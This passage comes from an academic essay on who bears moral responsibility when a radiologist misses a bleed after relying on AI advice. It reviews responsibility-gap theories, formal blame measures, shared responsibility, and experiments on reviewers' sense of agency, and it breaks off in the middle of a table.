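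The radiologist is now in Bob's position. Accepting the advice is safe if it is correct and rejecting it is safe if it is wrong, so the radiologist does not know which action is safe. The software cannot guarantee safety either, because the radiologist might reject correct advice. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm, which leaves a responsibility gap.

The radiologist has more information than Bob. In the invented example, only one in 381 of the software's "clear" verdicts is wrong, so accepting one is far more likely to be right than rejecting it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) proposes a condition that takes such odds into account. Roughly, a person who causes an outcome is responsible for it only if they believed that another action would have made it less likely. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious and accepts the verdict would not meet this condition.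 The radiologist is therefore not responsible under either approach, and the gap here looks more like an accident that is nobody's fault than a flaw in the procedure.

Most real cases lie between these two. The radiologist in the example recognised 10 of the 25 wrong verdicts as wrong. For each of the other 15, the answer depends on whether the radiologist could have seen the bleed by looking properly.

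### Safe rejection and independent checks

One way to close the gap is to make it safe to reject the AI's verdict. Suppose that rejecting a "clear" verdict only sends the scan to a second radiologist, who never misses a bleed, and that the extra review causes no harmful delay. The first radiologist still cannot tell which verdicts are wrong, but now knows that rejecting a verdict will always prevent harm, and so is responsible for accepting a wrong one.

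Naumov and Tao similarly let Bob withdraw from the race. He is then responsible if he wins, because he knew how to lose, but a responsibility gap remains if he loses. In the radiologist's case, the remaining gap is harmless because it concerns only patients who came to no harm.

The drawback is that a radiologist can now be held responsible for behaving sensibly. To be sure of avoiding responsibility, the radiologist would have to reject all 9,525 "clear" verdicts, rejecting 380 correct ones for every wrong one, and the software would save no work. Rejecting a verdict also usually carries some risk in a hospital, because a second opinion takes time and a repeat scan means more radiation. The idea fits a lawyer better, because leaving an AI-suggested court case out of a brief is often close to harmless.

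If rejecting the software's advice is always safe, right advice would have prevented the harm whatever the radiologist did. Oddly, the software then also passes the formal test, if we count "give right advice" as an option it could have chosen.

The other way to close the gap is to let the radiologist find out whether the advice is right before deciding. Suppose they can run a perfect independent check, such as a full reading of the scan without seeing the software's advice. They then know a strategy that prevents harm, which is to run the check and follow its result. Under the test, they are responsible if they ignore the result or never run the check. This agrees with the view of the philosophers who do not excuse avoidable ignorance.

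| What the radiologist can do | Responsible if they accept wrong advice | Responsible if they reject right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tell right advice from wrong | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Not tell, with no safe option | Nobody | Nobody |
| Not tell, but reject safely | Radiologist and, formally, the software | No harm occurs |
| Not tell, but run a perfect check | Radiologist | Radiologist |

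If a full independent reading took five minutes, checking every "clear" verdict would take about 794 hours, or nearly 32 hours for each of the 25 wrong ones. A hospital that provided those hours would have a radiologist responsible for each missed bleed, but it would be paying for two complete readings of almost every scan.

No real check is perfect, which is a problem for the strict test, because it holds reviewers responsible only if they could have guaranteed preventing the harm. If a full reading still misses one bleed in ten, the radiologist cannot guarantee that, so under the strict test they are not responsible even if they never opened the images.

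*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) avoids this result by measuring responsibility as the probability of harm under the agents' actual choices minus the lowest probability they could have achieved. In its example, a car will certainly be late if it turns left and has a 20 per cent chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, only 0.8 of the lateness is attributable to that choice. Now suppose the software has wrongly marked a scan clear, and a quick look misses the bleed 60 per cent of the time while a full reading misses it 10 per cent of the time. A radiologist who takes the quick look is responsible to the degree of 0.5. No one is responsible for the remaining 0.1, because a full reading would have carried that risk too.

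### Measuring blame against another policy

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also compare probabilities, but they compare what happened with a chosen reference policy, usually a human working without AI:

blame = max(0, P(harm under the policy used) − P(harm under the reference policy))

If the policy used is the safer one, the difference is negative and counts as zero. Qi and colleagues also allow multiplying the blame by a factor of at most 1, which lowers it when the policy makes decisions cheaper.

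In the example of 10,000 scans, the radiologist misses 15 bleeds with the software and 50 without it. The probabilities of a miss are 0.0015 and 0.0050, a difference of −0.0035, so the blame for using the software is zero. A hospital that owned the software and switched it off would get a blame score of 0.0035. These scores seem right for judging whether to use the software.

The overall measure does not account for the harm to a patient whose bleed the radiologist would have found without the software. On the earlier estimates, between two and 13 of the 15 patients could be in this position. The measure is zero however many there are, because it offsets them against the larger number of patients whom the software helped.

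The hospital's score also depends on the reference policy. In the best case described earlier, only two or three bleeds go undetected, partly because the software's misses are no harder to see than other bleeds. Compared with that case, the same hospital would score 0.0012 or 0.0013. This reference is too demanding, because the hospital cannot make faint bleeds easier to see. But "no AI at all" is a very lenient reference for a hospital that could have shown reviewers the software's verdict later or given them more time.

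Qi and colleagues' own figures do not follow the formula closely. In a study of essay grading, they subtracted the agreement score between the human-AI grades and the correct ones, 0.478, from 1 to get a blame of 0.522. They did not compare the human-AI grades with those of human graders alone. In a study of chest X-rays, they used the fall in a combined accuracy score, from 0.896 to 0.831. Neither figure is a difference in the probability of harm.

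For individual harms they propose a separate rule. A harm is "avoidable" if the human working alone would have decided correctly, and "inevitable" if the human alone would have made the same mistake. It also matters whether the AI had flagged the case, meaning that it had asked a human to decide. The rule and the X-ray results fit in a small table:

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray study |
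|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | The human who decided | 2 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The X-ray study used a weaker image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor, so its counts illustrate the rule but are not evidence about hospitals.

The rule for flagged, inevitable harms is hard to defend because it assigns the harm to the human alone. Qi and colleagues describe inevitable outcomes as beyond the abilities of both human and AI. If so, the human could not have prevented the harm and, by Naumov and Tao's test, is not responsible for it.

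One problem with the formal definition of "inevitable" harm is that it asks what the human *would* have done alone, while Naumov and Tao ask what the human *could* have done. A careless radiologist who would have missed an obvious bleed with or without software could still have found it by looking. The harm is "inevitable" under the definition, yet it is reasonable to blame the radiologist. A careful radiologist who faces an invisible bleed falls into the same category but does not deserve the same blame.

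The rule also assumes that the AI decides by itself when it is confident and sends only uncertain cases to a human, as in Qi and colleagues' model. Most of the errors in the X-ray study never reached the stand-in doctor, so it makes sense to blame the design of the flagging. In the head-scan case, however, the radiologist sees and signs every scan, including those on which the software is confidently wrong.

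If we treat every scan as flagged for that reason, the rule strangely makes the radiologist answer for the bleeds they would have missed anyway, and the AI and its designers answer for those the radiologist would have found alone. But the second group contains the bleeds that the radiologist had the best chance of catching, for instance by reading the scan before looking at the AI's verdict, so the could-have-prevented test would tend to divide the 15 misses the other way round. There is a case for blaming a designer whose software misled a competent reader, but Qi and colleagues' reason, that the AI should have asked for help, does not apply when a human was already looking.

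### Duties, effort and who set up the choice

All these tests depend only on what an agent could have changed, regardless of whether changing it was the agent's job. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a driver who stops at a yellow light and ends up in a collision with a lorry. He counts as responsible because driving on would have avoided the crash, even if he was entitled to stop. By the same logic, a hospital porter who could have stopped the patient from leaving might be as responsible as the radiologist.

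Someone's duties can also make them answerable for a particular harm they could not have prevented. Beckers notes that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, but leaves this kind of responsibility out of the definition. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build on this kind of responsibility in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They write about AI agents that act without approval at each step, but their argument also applies when approval is required. They argue that a person whose role is to guard against a type of harm had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, even if they could not have foreseen the harm when it came. That person therefore owes an explanation, though they may deserve no blame. On this view, someone still has to answer to the patient in the drawing-straws version of the head-scan case. Baum and colleagues leave open the separate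 question of who should pay compensation.

The could-have-prevented test also clears people who seem plainly responsible. In an example that Beckers discusses, two snipers shoot the same victim through the heart at the same moment. Both are responsible for the death, but neither could have prevented it by holding fire. A milder case could arise in a hospital that treats a bleed only if two radiologists both report it. If both carelessly miss a bleed, each can say that reporting it would not have guaranteed treatment. Mohsen and Naumov describe an alternative, "best-effort" responsibility, that would hold both radiologists responsible because neither took the action most likely to help. But it makes sense only when everyone acts once and at the same time, so it does not fit a radiologist who responds to software.

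The principle behind the test is disputed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against it in 1969, though writers in this field often credit it to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells his example, in which Jones does something for his own reasons while Black stands ready to force him if he wavers. Black never intervenes, so Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Suppose a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong verdict of "clear" without opening the images, unaware that a computer fault would have changed any rejection back to "clear". The radiologist could not have prevented the harm, but the fault is a poor excuse. A defender of the principle can reply that the radiologist is to blame for not looking, which they could have avoided, rather than for the harm.

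Effort matters to reviewers more than such puzzles do. Naumov and Tao's test counts a strategy whether it takes a second or an hour. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), about people who approve computer code written by AI agents, argues that when time and attention are fixed, more automation widens the gap between formally approving something and understanding it. The reviewer can still refuse, so the test's result stays the same even as using that power well becomes less and less realistic. Qi and colleagues do include cost, but their discount lowers the blame for a policy that saves money. A hospital that cut the reading time per scan could therefore be blamed less for the decision that made the radiologist's check less reliable.

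*Higher-Order Responsibility* defines a kind of responsibility that can include the people who set up the choice. An agent is "second-order" responsible for a harm if nobody was responsible in the ordinary sense but the agent could have ensured that somebody would be. For example, a reviewer assigned to a conference paper is responsible if it goes unreviewed, but if the chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair is responsible for that gap in responsibility. The formal definition assumes that everyone can see earlier choices, but the idea extends naturally to a hospital that gives its radiologists no means of checking the software.

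Such a hospital could meet the standard too easily, simply by adding a button that requests a full independent reading, even if the queue left radiologists no time to use it. The radiologist would then have a strategy that prevents harm, and would be responsible for every missed bleed. The hospital would no longer be second-order responsible for anything, and its radiologists would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

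## Who bears the AI's share of a joint mistake

If a radiologist and diagnostic software both miss a bleed, both errors contribute to the harm, but only the radiologist can answer to the family for it. Writers disagree about who is responsible for the software's share. Some conclude that nobody is, while others assign it to the radiologist, to the developer and the hospital, or to an organisation as a whole.

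### Two readers who must both approve

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980, with government officials in mind. He rejected two common answers, which are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the whole group responsible. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed and whether that official's excuses were valid.

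When two people make a joint mistake, we can usually assign responsibility by asking whether each could have prevented the harm. Suppose a hospital sends patients home after a head injury only if two radiologists clear the scan. If either objects, the patient stays for observation and the staff find any bleed in time. The first radiologist clears a scan that shows a thin bleed, the second agrees, and the patient goes home. Each could have prevented the harm by objecting, whatever the other did, so both are counterfactually responsible.

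When two radiologists make the same mistake, neither can claim to be only half responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, adopts a principle from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, because another person's failure does not excuse one's own.

Now suppose the hospital replaces the first radiologist with software and keeps the rule. The software could also have kept the patient in hospital by flagging the scan. But Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans*, points out that AI tools have no intentions that express values and cannot suffer punishment or feel shame. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the opposite view, but most writers agree with Giubilini, which leaves only one party answerable for the mistake instead of two.

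The radiologist left to answer for the mistake may also have less information to go on. A human colleague could have mentioned that the patient moved during the scan, or that one area was hard to read. The software usually gives a finding without reasons, and the radiologist has never seen the developer's test results, which might show a weakness with thin bleeds.

Most advisory systems have less power than this, because the radiologist can overrule either a flag or a "clear". The software's error still contributed to the harm, since a flag would probably have made the radiologist look again, and that contribution is the AI's share.

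### Shared responsibility as the price of a second check

People distrust shared responsibility because each party can blame the other. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) ask whether a decision procedure can avoid it. They study procedures in which people act one after another and see everything that happened before. They call a procedure "diffusion-free" if no outcome has two counterfactually responsible agents. They prove that a two-agent procedure is diffusion-free only if one agent is a dictator, who can guarantee any of the possible outcomes from the start, whatever the other does.

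The two radiologists show why. The first can end the matter by objecting. If the first clears the scan, the second can still choose either outcome, and if the second also clears it, both could have prevented the harm. To rule this out, a procedure must not let anyone settle the matter before the last decision, so earlier participants can influence only who makes that decision. With two people, the procedure is then a contest over who decides. In a finite contest with one winner and one loser, one side can always force a win, so one of the two is a dictator from the beginning. With three or more people, nobody needs that much power at the start, but one person still ends up deciding alone.

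Responsibility can be divided even when one agent is a dictator. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version of the US Constitution, Congress is a dictator because it can kill a bill at once or pass it over the President's veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it.

The same can happen in a hospital. Suppose the head of radiology suspects a missed bleed and asks a colleague whether to call the patient back. If the colleague agrees, the hospital recalls the patient. If the colleague says no and the head drops the matter, both are responsible, even though the head could have overruled the colleague.

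The person who makes the final decision is solely responsible only if nobody else could have stopped the harm. This is true when the reviewer can always overrule the AI, but not when both must approve. Whenever two parties can each stop a harm and neither does, both are responsible. A hospital that wants only one responsible person for each missed bleed would have to give up the second independent safeguard, which seems worse for patients.

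The theorem does not apply when people vote by secret ballot, because they then act at the same time. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote can be diffusion-free without a dictator. But nobody is responsible for the result, as with the dean's committee.

Different people can also be responsible for different aspects of an outcome, which Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call "fragmentation". For example, the radiologist might answer for finding no bleed and the emergency doctor for judging the patient fit to leave, while nobody answers for the discharge as a whole. Braham and van Hees proved that when a group's members all rank the options at once on fixed criteria, the procedure can avoid both fragmentation and gaps in responsibility, which they call "voids", only if it has a dictator.

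Such flaws can be very hard to find in a large organisation's rules. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula specifies which combinations of actions cause harm. To rule out a gap, one must show that *for every* harmful sequence, *some* participant had an action that would have prevented harm *whatever* the later participants did. Computer scientists call the class of problems with this three-part pattern Π₃. Ruling out shared responsibility involves one part fewer (Π₂), and surprisingly, so does ruling out both flaws together.

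Jiang and Naumov prove that these problems are among the hardest in their classes, so under standard assumptions no efficient method solves every case. Thirty participants with two options each can already produce more than a billion combinations. A procedure with one AI and one reviewer is easy to check on paper, so the result matters more for a hospital whose rules are short but interact in many ways.

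They also show that the order of decisions can sometimes close a responsibility gap. In their example, a woman and two men will be disqualified from a dance contest unless the woman's costume matches one of the men's. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if they are disqualified. But no order can remove shared responsibility that exists when everyone acts at once. So if the second radiologist read the scan after the first instead of at the same time, both would still be responsible.

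### Dividing the harm into halves

None of this says how large the AI's share is. One common way to calculate shares is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the result on joining, and takes the average. With two contributors, and *h* for the probability of harm, the formula is:

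AI's share = ½ [*h*(AI error only) − *h*(neither)] + ½ [*h*(both) − *h*(failed review only)]

Suppose harm requires both an AI error and a failed review. If we add the AI error first, it contributes 0, and the failed review contributes 1 because harm occurs only once both are present. Reversing the order swaps these contributions, so each has an average share of one half.

| Situation | Harm from AI error only | Harm from failed review only | Harm from both | AI's share | Reviewer's share |
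|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm needs both failures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A quick look misses 60% of the bleeds that the software missed, and a full reading 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The hospital treats a bleed only if the software and the radiologist both report it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second situation, under Mu and Najib's measure, the radiologist is responsible for 0.5 and nobody is responsible for the remaining 0.1. The Shapley value divides the 0.5 equally between the radiologist and the AI and assigns the 0.1 to the AI. In the third situation, neither party is counterfactually responsible, but the Shapley value gives each a half.

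These shares depend heavily on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose we replace "AI error" with two causes, the developer's badly chosen threshold and the hospital's failure to test the software locally. If the harm required both of these and the failed review, each of the three would have a one-third share. The radiologist's share would fall from a half to a third even though they had done nothing differently. Zimmerman objects to dividing responsibility like a pie in this way.

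Philosophers have also tried to make responsibility proportional to causal contribution, but Kiener explains why this does not settle how much responsibility each party bears. If causing something means transferring energy to it, people who can cause a harm only together each contribute less than someone who could have caused it alone. If it means making a difference, they each contribute more, because the harm would not have happened without them. Shapley shares therefore seem better suited to dividing a bill than to measuring blame, and for either purpose someone still has to decide what to do with the AI's share.

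### The case for letting it lapse

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that some harms caused by learning machines have nobody who can fairly answer for them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has this control and passes it to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do.
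3. The programmers of a learning machine lack it. They do not write the rules that a neural network follows and cannot read them in the network's internal values. If the machine goes on learning in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings that the programmers never see.
4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it has more information or works too fast.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

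If nobody has enough control, nobody is responsible for the AI's share of the mistake. Matthias notes that society already accepts this for ordinary accidents. For example, if a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and taxpayers or insurers bear the cost.

The third premise is weaker if the head-scan software does not change between updates. The developer can then measure how often it misses bleeds, but cannot predict which patient's bleed it will miss next. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. But people often answer for risks they knew only as percentages. A developer who knows that the software misses one thin bleed in five, and sells it without a warning, has made a choice that affects many patients, even without knowing which ones.

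The fourth premise is harder to defend for advisory AI. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, and in a footnote he considers having an expert check its results. He calls this "the trivial solution" and dismisses it because nobody would need the machine if an expert were always available. That reason no longer holds, since hospitals use software alongside radiologists, hoping that the two together will miss fewer bleeds. But his point about information still holds, because a radiologist may be present and still be unable to tell when the software is wrong. For advisory AI, his argument therefore supports a smaller gap than the one he described, limited to errors that the developer could not have foreseen and the radiologist could not have detected.

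Many philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, divide them into two groups. The first group appeals to professional standards and argues that if the hospital has tested the software properly and doctors accept its use as good care, a miss within the expected error rate wrongs nobody, so no responsibility is missing. Alex London adds that doctors' own intuitive judgements are often just as hard to explain. The second group traces responsibility back to a person, such as whoever chose to use the AI.

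Lang and colleagues reply that the first group needs to prove, but only assumes, that meeting the standard of care is morally enough. Their reply seems right about the standard, but it does not show that someone is to blame for every unlucky miss. They argue against the second group that tracing the causes does not lead to one person, because so many people contribute to the outcome.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard regards responsibility as a flexible practice that already copes with cases in which blame is out of place. People sometimes exempt someone from blame but still manage their behaviour, and Tigard thinks they can treat AI systems similarly, by controlling and retraining them. This would help future patients, but it would not give an explanation to the family of a patient who had already been harmed.

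Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would matter even if it existed. Whether or not anyone is to blame, a fund can compensate the patient and an investigation can find the cause, which addresses some of the usual worries. That leaves the wish for someone to blame, and it is not obvious that a family has a right to this when everyone acted well. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that some gaps are welcome because they spare people impossible moral choices. His argument might apply to deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, but it does not apply to the head scan, because finding the bleed involves no moral dilemma.

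Some evidence suggests that the public holds no human responsible for part of the AI's share. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, asked 1,653 people in Germany to rate the responsibility of everyone involved in a diagnosis made by a physician with advice from either a colleague or an AI. For wrong diagnoses, the humans' ratings totalled 15.77 points with a colleague and 13.70 with an AI, perhaps partly because the AI version had one human fewer to rate. Adding the AI's rating raised the second total to 15.56. Respondents seem to have assigned much of the missing responsibility to the AI, which cannot explain itself or make amends.

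Some of the disagreement is about what "responsibility" means. Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that the two sides often talk past each other because they do not state their assumptions about it. Matthias asks who had enough control to deserve blame, while Tigard asks how people should respond when something goes wrong. After a missed bleed, there may be no one who had enough control to deserve blame, but the hospital can still have much to do in response.

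### Leaving it with the reviewer

Hospitals can also hold the person who signed the report responsible for all of the harm. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci takes a similar view. He argues that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the result, just as they would if they threw darts at a board to decide who gets scarce treatment.

Lang and colleagues test this view on a case they call the "deferential radiologist". A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a more accurate AI is highly confident that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he follows its advice and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, the radiologist would have kept to his own correct judgement.

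Unlike someone throwing darts, the radiologist compared two judgements and chose the one more likely to be right, rather than using the AI to carry out a decision he had already made. Lang and colleagues find it strange to hold him responsible for the whole harm, since he worked with the AI and working together is normally a reason to share responsibility. In their view, he bears all of it only because nobody can blame the AI. They still hold him responsible for his own part, such as any duty to seek another opinion.

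*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a similar case. Herbert, who hires staff for a company, rejects an applicant, April, because an accredited system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it is not. He made the decision, and April can reasonably expect him to explain it. Blaming him for the bias would be much harder to justify.

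Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, gives another reason to doubt that the AI's share belongs to the reviewer: the decision may not be entirely the reviewer's own. Most of the debate concerns accountability, which Zeiser understands as being a fair target for blame or sanctions, but Zeiser focuses on attributability. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects that person's own value judgements. For example, a recruiter might care about diversity but be wary of workaholics. If she uses a system that ranks candidates by weights she does not know, her choice may partly reflect priorities she never accepted. Zeiser calls this an "attributability gap", and it can arise even if the system makes no error.

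Susan must either know and endorse the system's values or be able to adjust them. It would not be enough for her priorities to happen to match the system's. Zeiser also argues that even systems that only supply information, without making a recommendation, can influence decisions in ways that make them less the user's own.

Although the head-scan software only reports whether there is a bleed, its threshold reflects a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more bleed. A radiologist who has never seen the threshold has not endorsed that judgement. If the software misses a faint bleed because the developer wanted fewer false alarms, the radiologist may answer for reading the scan carelessly, but the developer decided how many such bleeds the software would miss.

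### Passing it to the developer and the hospital

The developer and the hospital made most of the choices that determine how often the software errs and how easily a radiologist can notice its mistakes. In a footnote, Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Kiener's argument for this does not depend on anyone being at fault.

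Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. The family can reasonably ask him to acknowledge what happened, explain how he was driving and assure them that he took care. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable in this way for any harm they helped cause and were obliged to guard against, even if they did everything right. Giubilini describes another of Kiener's examples, in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase that nobody could have expected behind it. That person owes no explanation because people have no general duty to guard against breaking vases.

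By this standard, a missed bleed leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. The engineers, the testers, the hospital managers and the radiologist all contributed, and guarding against missed bleeds was part of everyone's job. Someone who contributed only a little still has a duty to answer, though it may be less pressing. Kiener worries that a family cannot question everyone, and that picking out one person would be arbitrary and unjust.

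This is a convincing reply to the claim that nobody is responsible, though partly because Kiener asks only for an explanation, not blame. Kiener accepts that blame may still be appropriate if the explanations reveal a fault. Anyone who insists that someone must deserve blame for every missed bleed will still see a gap in responsibility.

One way out of Kiener's dilemma is for people to volunteer. In *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener considers whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. If a hospital volunteers to answer, the family is no longer picking it out arbitrarily. Lang and colleagues use this idea to divide the AI's share among several parties. They distinguish four gaps and propose who should take on each of them:

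| Gap | What somebody has to do | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foresee when and for whom the AI will err, and prevent the harm | Developer |
| Explanatory | Explain to the patient how the AI reached its result | Clinicians and hospital |
| Retrospective accountability | Answer for past harm and make up for it | Clinicians and hospital |
| Corrective | Stop the same error from happening again | Developer |

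The radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely errs, that doing so caused serious harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might pay for the patient's losses even if it does not consider the error malpractice. The developer would use the error to improve the software.

Lang and colleagues think none of these parties is to blame. They argue that refusing to take responsibility would still be wrong, because everyone involved chose to use an AI whose individual errors nobody could predict, and accepted the consequences. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen calls this situation "forced supererogation", in which a person must choose between doing more than duty requires and doing something wrong but blameless. One objection is that an apology could invite a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues answer that a tool that reduces errors overall should also reduce lawsuits. That may be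 true for radiologists as a group, but it will not reassure a radiologist whose patient has just been harmed.

A more serious problem is that a party can volunteer for a job it is unable to do. Lang and colleagues identify the gaps by asking what clinicians can no longer do, such as explain an opaque result. But the developer cannot read the network's reasoning either, and cannot foresee which scan it will get wrong. The developer can make the software miss fewer thin bleeds and warn hospitals about the rest, which is a more modest task than a reader would infer from the table. The hospital may be able to explain why it bought the software and how well the software performs, but not why the software missed this bleed.

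The proposal also depends on everyone's goodwill. On Lang and colleagues' own account, a developer deserves no blame for refusing to help. The clinician, who has to face the patient, is likely to feel the most pressure to volunteer.

### Organisations as bearers of responsibility

Christian List, a philosopher who works on group agency, points out that people already hold companies responsible as single agents. As Krügel and colleagues summarise his argument, the responsibility of all the humans involved may not cover the full harm that an AI causes. To avoid a gap, people might have to hold the AI itself responsible, much as they do with companies. On this view, anyone who accepts that companies can be moral agents has no reason in principle to exclude AI systems.

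The analogy shows that responsibility need not belong to a human being, but it gives weaker support for holding the software that reads head scans responsible. A company can discuss its mistakes, explain its decisions through its staff, change its rules and pay compensation from its own money, while the software can do none of these things. If a court ordered the software to pay, the money would have to come from its owner, its developer or an insurer, so an organisation would still bear the AI's half.

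*Uncovering the gap* presents a starker choice, in which either the responsibility gap for individuals turns out to be the old problem of many hands or people have to accept that collective agents can be responsible. Missed bleeds may call for both approaches. Investigators can often find individuals who made poor choices, such as the manager who doubled the workload. If they find no one who did anything wrong, the hospital as a whole may still have failed, for example because no department was assigned to compare the software's results with later diagnoses.

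A hospital is well placed to bear the AI's share. It can see patterns of errors, and it still exists after the people who chose the software have left. It can also give the family one place to ask for an explanation, which makes the abundance of responsible people that Kiener describes easier to manage. The law already accepts something similar in vicarious liability.

Thompson's objection to collective responsibility still applies. If "the hospital" answers for every missed bleed, the manager who set the rota may never have to explain it. Holding the hospital responsible therefore works best alongside questions about individuals. Zimmerman's principle allows this, since the hospital can be fully responsible for a missed bleed without reducing the manager's responsibility.

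It also does not settle who is responsible when the dispute is between organisations. The hospital can say that the developer hid the software's weakness, and the developer can say that the hospital ignored the instructions. This is the problem of many hands again, with two organisations instead of two radiologists. A contract between them could settle in advance which one pays, but neither the patient nor the radiologist would be a party to it.

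## How working with an AI changes the sense of responsibility

A radiologist can be responsible for a missed bleed without feeling responsible. Feeling responsible matters before any harm occurs, because a radiologist who thinks the software shares the decision may look less carefully at the scan.

In the proposed process, the software seems to share the decision, so the radiologist feels less in control of the result and therefore less responsible for it. The radiologist then checks less, or accepts a result they would not have chosen alone. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the first step, feeling less in control, in terms of the "sense of agency", the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their outcomes. People working with AI may lose some of this feeling even if they keep as much control as before.

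Separate evidence is needed to show that working with an AI makes reviewers feel less responsible and that feeling less responsible makes them check less. A radiologist might feel less responsible and still read every scan properly out of habit. They might also check less for a reason unrelated to responsibility, such as a long run of correct verdicts from the AI.

### When only one option is left

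In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues tested the effect of restricting people's choices. They asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone in ten simulated flights. In each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available depending on the participant's group.

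The AI never greyed out the right action in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants could judge a failure. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants who had only one action to select felt less responsible than those who had two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about why it happened. The other three groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so people seemed to feel responsible as long as they had some choice.

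Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract states that these judgements did not change, but its results section reports a significant overall effect and a difference between the groups with one and six actions. The paper describes the judgements only as having "varied more" with one action, so it is unclear whether those participants shifted responsibility to the AI.

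No participant could have prevented the last crash, so by the could-have-prevented test none was responsible for it. Those who had several actions to choose from felt responsible anyway, perhaps because they assumed that another button would have saved the drone. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the number of buttons rather than on how much control they had. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which leave people feeling responsible without a real way to prevent harm.

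Being able to reject an AI's advice is different from having a second action to choose. Participants with one action could also reject the advice, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because rejecting it did nothing to save the drone. A loan officer who can reject a recommendation but has no authority to make a different decision is closer to this group, while a radiologist who can overrule a "clear" verdict and report a bleed has a real alternative.

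The experiment provides no evidence that feeling less responsible makes people careless. The group that had only one action to choose decided fastest and most accurately, because that action was the right one for nine flights. Participants also rated their responsibility only once, after a crash that followed nine flights of reliable support. They were probably not experienced drone operators, and their choices had no real consequences.

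### A partner that can step in

Most advisory AI leaves all the reviewer's options open, so it matters whether an AI's involvement alone can make people feel less in control. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) studied this with a virtual partner called Bobby.

Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it before it turned red. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if nobody stopped it in time. They worked alone in some rounds and with Bobby, which they knew was artificial, in others. Bobby appeared as a smiling face and could also stop the circle. Le and colleagues programmed it to step in on 30 per cent of trials, and only when the circle was close to full size.

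After each trial, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. They also took an indirect test of their sense of agency. People tend to underestimate the delay between a deliberate action and its effect, and some psychologists treat a larger underestimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. In this task, pressing the key produced a tone, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants held down a key for as long as they thought the delay had lasted.

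| Condition | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Estimated delay ÷ real delay, first experiment | Estimated delay ÷ real delay, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watches but cannot act | – | 70 | – | 0.87 |
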